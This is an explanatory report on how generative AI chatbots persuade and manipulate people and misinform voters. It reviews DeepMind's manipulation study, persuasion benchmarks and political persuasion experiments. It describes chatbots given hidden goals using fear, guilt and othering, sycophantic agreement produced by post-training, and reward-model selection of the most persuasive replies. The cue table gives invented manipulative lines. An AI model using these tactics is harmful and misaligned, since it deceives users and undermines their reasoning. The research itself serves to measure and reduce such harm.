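# Manipulation and persuasion by generative AI: risks to public information and trust

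## What does it mean to harm public information without breaking into any system?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, its best-known form, have become an ordinary way to look things up. In the United States, roughly a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day, about one in ten gets news from one, and 60 percent read AI-written summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The same technology can argue a political case with one voter for an hour or write posts for a thousand invented people, and it sometimes gives wrong answers. All of these can leave the public worse informed without anyone breaking into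 a computer system.

### The information ecosystem and the chatbots in it

An information ecosystem consists of the people, outlets, platforms and tools through which a public gets, checks and passes on information. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025) sorts its parts into people, the technologies they use, and the outputs they make and share, such as news stories and social media posts. Even for the date of a county election, the ecosystem includes the clerk who publishes it, the local paper that prints it, the neighbour who forwards a screenshot, the search engine and, increasingly, the chatbot.

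Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. Pre-training comes first and takes the most computing power. The model predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever a prediction is wrong. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information about the world, including some from outdated web pages, but it can only continue a text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Developers give it examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human raters prefer. Raters do not always prefer the accurate answer, so the model can learn to please people.

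To turn the model into a product, a company adds a chat window and filters, and often connects the model to web search. It usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the chatbot that users usually don't see. An airline's prompt might limit the chatbot to questions about flights and tell it to be cheerful. A company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so two chatbots built on the same model can behave quite differently, which complicates testing. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developers' interfaces, and they warn that the consumer apps may have other system prompts and extra election safeguards.

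### Three ways to get the date wrong

Suppose an election is on Tuesday 3 November, but a voter believes it is on Wednesday the 4th. An intruder may have changed the date on the county's election website, a chatbot may have given the wrong date when the voter asked, or a thousand fake accounts may have repeated the wrong date until a friend passed it on. The voter misses the election in all three cases, but only the first involves a breach, which means accessing, altering or disrupting a computer system or its data without authorisation.

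All three have a near precedent. *Hackers who breached Arizona election website aimed at other targets, too* (Votebeat, 2025) reports that in June 2025 an intruder got into a server at the Arizona Secretary of State's Office by uploading code through a portal meant for candidates' photographs. The intruder then replaced candidates' pictures on the results pages with an image of Ayatollah Khomeini. The results came from a different server, and according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), the attack compromised neither the results nor voter registration information. Someone with the same control over a page of polling dates could change a date just as easily.

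A chatbot can give voters false information without anyone breaking into a system. When de la Fuente and colleagues put voters' questions to six models in June 2026, two replies from Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. Muse Spark also gave 4 August for Arizona's primary, which the state had moved to 21 July earlier that year. Across all six models, the researchers saw no sign in the cited sources that anyone had successfully manipulated the training data. Election rules are easy to get wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines and polling places differ by state, county and precinct and change with every cycle, and that a voter who trusts an outdated answer can miss a deadline.

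Fake accounts spread false election dates well before chatbots were common. On the day of the 2018 midterms, a handful of Twitter accounts, some with more than 10,000 followers, told people to vote on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Trolls with a taste for misinformation roil waters on election day* (2018). Twitter suspended about 1,500 accounts over false election dates that year. Wyrich's *Twitter suspends 1,500 accounts as part of election date hoax* cites a New York Times report that the people behind them had posed as left-wing activists. The tactic is older than the internet. The Brennan Center's *Digital disinformation and vote suppression* describes a long American history of deceiving certain voters to keep them from the polls.

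The cases differ greatly in how much a defender has to work with. In Arizona, a security tool raised an alert, and staff shut the portal and blocked the intruder's addresses. Muse Spark's wrong date could not have set off such an alert, because nobody had done anything without permission. The Twitter hoaxers broke the company's rules on misleading election content, but they posted as any user would and did not breach its security.

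Many official definitions of a breach are narrower than the one above. The glossary entry *breach* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only personally identifiable information, and *Data Breach*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, excludes attacks that only knock a website offline. Even the vandalised Arizona pages might not qualify under these definitions, since officials said the intruder had reached no voter data and were still checking for other private information a month later. NIST's entry for *compromise* is closer to the definition above because it includes unauthorised modification. The broad definition makes for a fairer comparison, and even the broadest reasonable one excludes the chatbot and the fake accounts.

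Permission is what draws the line, and it can produce odd results. If the company behind a chatbot rewrites the system prompt so that answers discourage postal voting, no breach has occurred, because the company may edit its own product. If an employee makes the same edit behind the company's back, that is unauthorised alteration and therefore a breach. The voter reads identical words either way. (Integrity, in the computer-security sense, means protection against unauthorised changes of this sort, and is no guarantee that the data are true.)

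### Four routes, and who may be behind them

Generative AI can affect what the public believes in four ways. One is conversation, in which a chatbot argues a case to one person and answers their objections. This is persuasion, which means any attempt to change a belief or behaviour by communicating. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason.

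The design of an AI product can steer people without presenting an argument. An assistant that always lists one candidate first can influence a great many people without any of them noticing a message. An assistant that goes along with whatever its user already believes can also mislead many people. If post-training has made the model too agreeable and someone types "I vote on Wednesday, right?", the reply may confirm it even when the election is on another day.

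In organised campaigns, people hide behind accounts, websites or videos and use generative AI to write the material or run the accounts. Polluted answers are false claims in a chatbot's own replies to people who asked in good faith. Somebody may have planted the claim on the web for models to pick up, which requires no breach because anyone can publish a web page. The claim may also come from an old page that nobody took down. Rickli and Knappe add in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition* that models may feature disinformation prominently where little credible information exists, a gap that researchers call a data void. A campaign's web pages can also surface in a chatbot's answers, which combines the two routes.

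Different actors can cause harm by the same route. People usually suspect an outside campaigner, such as a foreign state, a political party or a group of hoaxers like those of 2018. The company that runs a chatbot has more reach than any of them, because it controls the post-training, the system prompt and the design, and can bias millions of conversations, deliberately or through carelessness. A business that builds a customer chatbot on another firm's model can also introduce mistakes through the instructions and data it adds.

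Companies have already had to pay for wrong answers on their own sites. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a catalogue of AI incidents and the responses to them, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He paid full fare, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

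Sometimes no particular person causes the harm. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots moderate election questions, warns of "misinformation by default" as well as "propaganda as a service". It attributes wrong answers to the fact that the models predict text, and nothing in that process checks the facts. The usual terms fit such cases poorly. Rickli and Knappe, like most writers on the subject, use disinformation for falsehoods that someone spreads in order to deceive, and misinformation for those that people share unknowingly. Both definitions depend on a person's state of mind, but no person stated Muse Spark's wrong date, either knowingly or unknowingly.

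### Three kinds of damage

The simplest harm is a false belief, such as when a voter has the wrong election date. People can also stop believing true things. A voter who has seen three different dates in a week may ignore the county's correct notice too. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls these two failures credulity and cynicism, and argues that both help anyone who can exploit confusion or delay.

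Reducing belief in false claims can also reduce belief in true ones. If 40 people in 100 believe a false polling date and 80 in 100 believe a true statement about postal voting, a month of alarming news about fakes might lower those figures to 30 and 70. Fewer people would then have the date wrong, but fewer would accept the true statement, and the public would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

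Public debate can also stop reflecting what people think. If one operator runs a thousand accounts that all demand an end to postal voting, legislators and neighbours may take this for a popular view. Ferrara writes of a capacity to manufacture "public consensus", and Rickli and Knappe write of "synthetic consensus". The accounts can mislead people about what others think even if they state no falsehoods and change no reader's mind about postal voting.

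A test that counts only false statements will miss some of the harm. A leaflet can mislead voters without saying anything false if it dwells on long queues at one polling place and leaves out that early voting has none. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a related point about individuals in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on "constructive, veridical information" in their judgements and decisions, and include "constructive" to rule out truths used to mislead.

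Damage to a whole debate is probably the hardest kind to measure, and most experiments measure effects on individuals instead. Wanless and colleagues observe that nobody can tell how a new technology has changed an information ecosystem without knowing what the ecosystem was like before, and that researchers have done little to track such ecosystems over time.

### How to read the size of an effect

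An experiment on persuasion usually assigns people at random to a treatment group, which sees a message or talks with a chatbot, or a control group, which does not. The effect is the difference between the groups afterwards. In an invented example, participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour holding all local elections by post. The control group averages 50 and the treatment group 54, so the effect is 4 points. Everyone may have moved by 4 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 40 while the rest stayed put, so the result does not mean that 4 percent of people changed sides. Someone who moved from 70 to 74, for instance, already favoured the idea.

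The standard deviation describes how widely answers spread around their average. If it is 25 points here, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 standard deviations. Assuming that answers follow a bell curve, this shift would move a person from the middle of the control group to a score above about 56 percent of it. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies with different scales. For example, a shift of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also 0.16 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a "small" effect could still decide a close election. Among like-minded people with a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same 4-point shift would be 0.4 standard deviations.

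Odds ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person believes the false date. If 20 people in 100 believe it in the control group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 in 100 believe it in the treatment group, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The number of believers rose by half, from 20 to 30, so an odds ratio of 1.7 does not mean 70 percent more believers. For rare beliefs, a large ratio can mean very few additional believers. If 10 people in 10,000 believe the date in the control group, an odds ratio of 1.7 means about seven more believe it in a treatment group of the same size.

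Any two groups will differ a little by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 4-point effect above has a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way. With 100 in each, the margin is about 7 points, so researchers could not distinguish a 4-point effect from no effect.

Where the experiment takes place matters at least as much as the unit. In a survey experiment, researchers assign recruited participants to see a message or hold a conversation, then ask their views. A field experiment is a randomised study of people going about an activity much as they normally would. Suppose researchers pay 2,000 people to take part in a survey experiment. Half of them read a leaflet on postal voting and end up 5 points more favourable than the rest. The researchers then post the leaflet to 10,000 randomly chosen households and leave another 10,000 alone. If people in one household in ten read it,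 and reading has the same effect as before, the average difference between the two groups is half a point. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the effect of reading the leaflet and the second measures the effect of posting it.

Field experiments can also measure what people do, such as whether they vote, while survey experiments often measure only what people say. But it would be unethical for researchers to mail a false polling date to 10,000 households to see how many people fail to vote as a result. For the most harmful messages, the best evidence researchers can get may come from survey experiments that correct the message soon afterwards.

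## When does persuasion become manipulation, and how is it measured?

Most attempts to change someone's mind do no harm. Few people would object to a chatbot that persuades a smoker to see a doctor. Philosophers have argued for decades over when such influence starts to bypass or weaken a person's reasoning and so becomes manipulation. To count manipulative replies, an experimenter has to choose an exact definition.

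### Manipulation and its neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) set out the definitions that Google DeepMind later used in its tests. It divides persuasion into rational and manipulative kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does; it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the person's decision-making.

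Suppose a campaign sets up a chatbot to get people to vote by post. The chatbot could use rational persuasion by pointing out that the user's polling place is an hour away. It could use deception, planting a false belief by saying that the polling place has closed when it hasn't. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. The chatbot could also manipulate without saying anything false, by bringing up crushes and fights to a user who is anxious about crowds until they can't face going. Coercion leaves only one sensible option, as when an employer's chatbot threatens to sack anyone who takes time off to vote in person. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any. For example, a registration form might have the box for a postal ballot already ticked.

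In practice, persuasion and manipulation mix. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Nudges are the most disputed of these. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits someone's weaknesses as a decision-maker. On their view, a nutrition label is harmless because it helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria works without diners noticing, so it is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to go at eye level. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), answers that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other,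 but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

Noggle sorts the main theories of manipulation into those that stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and finds problems with each. If bypassing reason means not engaging it at all, almost nothing counts as manipulation except subliminal advertising as people imagine it. If it means any influence that isn't rational, dressing up for an interview counts. Defining manipulation as trickery covers lies but seems to leave out nagging and peer pressure, while defining it as pressure leaves out lies.

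Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that the hidden-influence view has a similar gap. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She sees what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the tactic. Klenk objects that influence would then stop counting as manipulation whenever the target saw through it, which makes the public responsible for staying alert when the responsibility belongs to the manipulator. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which someone aims for an effect and picks a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons they might have. This definition covers the father's case well, but it is very broad. Klenk accepts that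 it includes parents who coax small children, and suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible.

### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which is any harm that follows. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. Good arguments for a healthier diet, for example, may start someone on an eating disorder. A chatbot that gets a user to vote on the right day by frightening them with an invented threat is still manipulative, even though the result is fine.

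Developers have mostly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also expect a harmful process to lead to harmful outcomes, since people whose judgement is impaired will make worse choices. DeepMind's later results bear on this empirical claim.

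Some philosophers doubt that manipulation takes away autonomy. Noggle reports Sarah Buss's argument that the target still makes the choice, and that much manipulation, such as that in courtship, is benign. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock's reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, anyone who claims that an online product takes away its users' autonomy would need evidence that it does.

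### Three hard cases

Outright lies are easy to classify. A harder case is a chatbot that gives only true, relevant facts about postal voting but hides that a political party set it up to win postal votes. The facts would pass El-Sayed and colleagues' test, so the verdict depends on whether hiding the sponsor counts as misrepresentation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the report of DeepMind's study, takes the stricter view that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. Klenk would ask whether the party cared about giving the user good reasons. The secrecy probably matters to the extent that it changes how the user weighs what they read. People are warier of a salesman than of a librarian, so hiding the party's role removes a reason to be careful.

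A chatbot can also give its user many accurate facts that all support one side. It might list forty postal ballots that went missing and never mention the millions that arrived. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion, and Noggle notes that selecting information may be manipulative even when the information is accurate. The number of facts may matter too. El-Sayed and colleagues regard arguments in jargon that the listener can't follow as disguised manipulation, and the same could be said of making more claims than anyone has time to check. One-sidedness can't be enough by itself, because barristers argue one side without manipulating the jury. But a jury knows that it will hear the other side, while someone who has asked a chatbot a neutral question may assume that the answer covers both sides.

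The hardest case is a chatbot that flatters its user without any goal, which post-training can produce by accident. If persuasion means an attempt to change someone's mind, this chatbot isn't persuading anyone and so can't be manipulating them. Susser and colleagues would also say it isn't manipulating anyone, because they require intent. But El-Sayed and colleagues' three conditions mention only what an output is likely to do and how, so flattery that plays on a user's vanity and strengthens a mistaken belief could meet all three.

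Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even when the manipulator is a person. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's theory as one that defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. Noggle's entry recounts a good example for the other side, Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious wish to do so. Marcia Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation.

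Software makes it harder to say whether manipulation requires intent. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out different designs and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could end up with tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Some philosophers say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and others would blame a designer who took too little care. The best definition depends on how it will be used. For assigning blame, it makes sense to ask what the designer meant or neglected. Intent is less useful for measurement, because flattery misleads a user just as badly when nobody meant it to, and testers can read a chatbot's replies far more easily than they can determine its intentions, if it has any.

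### DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model, on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated a view from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read on-screen flip cards with short arguments favouring one side. The rest, in two groups, talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. For both groups, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. The prompt for explicit steering also included instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, while the one for non-explicit steering included instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. At the end, the researchers explained the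 deception.

The policy questions included whether British police should use live facial recognition in public places. Participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group, not knowing that it was invented. In finance, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask for a financial adviser and stake a further $1 bonus on their choice. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower, gentler one. They could then ask for a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The stakes had to be low for ethical reasons.

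A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or the cards favoured, for example from 40 to 75. It counted as strengthened if someone already on that side, or exactly in the middle, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Subject | Flip cards | Chatbot, non-explicit steering | Chatbot, explicit steering |
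|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened belief | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Public policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
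| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot changed beliefs most in finance. Under explicit steering, the odds that a belief flipped were 3.44 times the odds with flip cards in finance, compared with 2.10 times in public policy and 1.42 times in health. The chatbot had smaller effects on what people did. More people signed petitions after talking to it, but the rise in donations from 12 to 15 percent could be due to chance. Finance was the only area where the chatbot clearly got more people to commit money.

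The cards were one-sided, like the chatbot in the example of the forty missing ballots. The study therefore measures how much more a chatbot moves people than slanted cards do, and the chatbot's effect compared with no message could be larger. The study also doesn't isolate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to good arguments as well as to tricks.

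The choice of cards may also explain part of the weak result in health. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, and they changed more beliefs than the cards on other subjects did. Under non-explicit steering, the chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick rigidly to its instructions. The weak result doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because a more fluent chatbot or duller cards might have reversed it.

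Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign a petition, donate or ask for an adviser, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. However, the comparison pools the different conditions, and the policy questions varied by country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition regardless of who or what had argued for it. The differences are a good reason not to apply one country's figures to another, but they only weakly suggest that the chatbot influenced people more in one country than in others.

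### Do manipulative techniques work?

The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative cues. They chose eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list after consulting outside experts. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have done wrong, or would by not acting | "Your grandmother marched for this vote, and you'd stay at home?" |
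| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or making up new ones | "People get hurt at polling places like yours." |
| Othering and maligning | Setting up an out-group and giving it bad qualities or unfair blame | "Only people who want to rig elections vote by post." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in the people and institutions around someone | "The county clerk won't tell you the truth about this." |
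| Doubt in perception | Making someone question their own memory or judgement | "You've probably misremembered. You do get dates wrong." |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Vote by post and your taxes will halve." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to do as a group does | "Everyone on your street has switched already." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a time limit or a shortage | "You have ten minutes left to apply." |

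A second language model checked the chatbot's replies in the public policy studies for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The chatbot therefore produced some manipulative replies when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues. The percentages don't cover finance or health because the researchers had checked the second model's judgments only on public policy.

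That judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples that academics had labelled. On a more difficult set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its verdicts matched those of human raters only 57 percent of the time. Experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would produce, and they agreed with laypeople even less. If people can't agree on what counts as guilt-tripping, a figure like 8.8 percent is best read as a rough estimate.

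Explicit steering more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but it often made no clear difference to the outcome. On public policy it flipped 49 percent of beliefs against 46 percent, a gap that chance could explain. In health, one of the exceptions, only explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did. Among the individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt tended to accompany less change of belief, while othering and doubt in environment tended to accompany more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The causation may even be reversed, if the model appealed to guilt mainly when participants were not changing their minds.

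*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. In it, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it. The researchers ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. The strategies these methods detected did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

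This weakens the hope that developers could predict how many people a model would sway by counting its manipulative replies before release. It also means that a chatbot with hardly any manipulative cues may still be very persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues' case for preventing process harm still holds if manipulation is wrong in itself, but their expectation that manipulation leads to worse outcomes needs stronger evidence than these experiments provide.

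*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, presents the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world". A note in the same post warns that behaviour in a controlled lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The note is more accurate, because the participants were paid, had to keep talking for five exchanges and risked a few dollars at most. DeepMind nevertheless uses such tests to judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, a threshold that is part of developers' safety frameworks.

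### Tests without people

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks don't use human participants. DarkBench, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, checks single replies for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tricks to keep the user talking. It has no listener whose beliefs could change. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks and which strategies it uses if it goes ahead, but Shen and colleagues list its dialogues as simulated by language models. Both benchmarks can show that a model will attempt manipulation, but not that the attempt would work on anyone.

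*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives success rates for two persuasion tests. In the first, ten models tried to talk another language model out of its opinion, and any shift in the intended direction counted as a success. They succeeded in 82 to 99 percent of conversations. In the second, they tried to change how a language model voted, and succeeded 65 to 94 percent of the time. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest success rate in the first test and the highest in the second.

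The listeners in this test were language models, which developers train to go along with users, and Liu and colleagues blame a "compliance-obedience bias" for how easily they gave way. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots can persuade almost anyone. When Liu and colleagues retrained two listeners to resist persuasion and tested them against the same persuaders, the average shift in opinion fell by 62 percent in one and 49 percent in the other. The score depends on the listener as well as the persuader, and it applies to people only if someone has shown that the listener reacts as people do.

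Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict how far each human participant had shifted, and the predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Simulated participants can also distort the count of manipulative replies. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with language models, the share of replies with a manipulative cue rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent under explicit steering and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones.

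## How persuasive are chatbots in experiments, and what makes them so?

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots can change people's political views comes from two studies published on the same day in December 2025. One tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. The other was far larger and varied the chatbots to find out why some are more persuasive than others. Both experiments surveyed participants' views immediately before and after the conversation.

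### Voters in three elections

In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens for the first of these studies, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe three rounds of messages in which the model had to stay respectful and factual while tailoring its case to the participant's stated preferences. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

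*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate hardly moved. The conversations seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

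The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, called this "shockingly large". A smaller test in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced double-digit shifts. One plausible explanation is that Americans had spent almost a decade forming a view of Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. The researchers didn't test this, but if it is right, chatbots have the most influence in contests that voters know little about, such as local elections and referendums.

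### What the comparison with advertising rests on

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that an ad had an effect of about one point. By that measure, the pro-Trump chatbot was only one and a half times as persuasive as an ad.

The figure for ads, however, comes from earlier experiments with other participants in other elections, not from Lin and colleagues' study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a comparison may not hold, because an ad might have had a different effect on the people who talked with the chatbots.

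Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test in August 2025, as part of an experiment with 12,988 people from Prolific, a paid survey website. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign ad arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others talked with a chatbot that argued the same thing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On this evidence, a chatbot is about one and a half times as persuasive as an ad, well short of four times.

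The researchers had planned a second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, but the ad showed up as a blank page. They instead used a figure for the same kind of ad from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the ad and 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is more trustworthy because it didn't rely on a figure from another study.

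These figures look larger than the American ones from Lin and colleagues partly because they use a different measure. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up supporting a policy, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counted in full. Some of the chatbots' advantage over the ad may also come from having more time to argue, which a longer video would share. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what an advocate can say in a minute.

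### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The second study from December 2025 covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had participants rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talk with a model that argued for that position, and rate it again. A control group had no such conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

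The models persuaded participants more in conversation than through a 200-word written message. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 percent) further than reading a message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52 percent) further. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because Argyle and colleagues' study was smaller and a small experiment can easily miss a difference of about three points.

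The main purpose of the British experiments was to compare ways of making a model more persuasive. One way was post-training, which used conversations from the first experiment, where the researchers had measured how far each participant's opinion moved. In the simpler of two methods, they trained models to imitate the chatbots in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In the other, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would shift. At each turn with a new participant, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

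Imitation achieved almost nothing, but choosing between drafts worked. The table compares these methods with the others that Hackenburg and colleagues tried.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model chooses replies, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
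| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open Llama models | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, from about 6 points to 9. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger and more expensive. Models the size of the small Llama can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a company that might refuse to help. The gain for commercial models was smaller, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

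The biggest difference in the table came from post-training that OpenAI did independently of the experiment. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, apparently of the same size, and the later one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. A developer could therefore make its chatbot better at changing political opinions without noticing, unless it tests each new version for persuasiveness.

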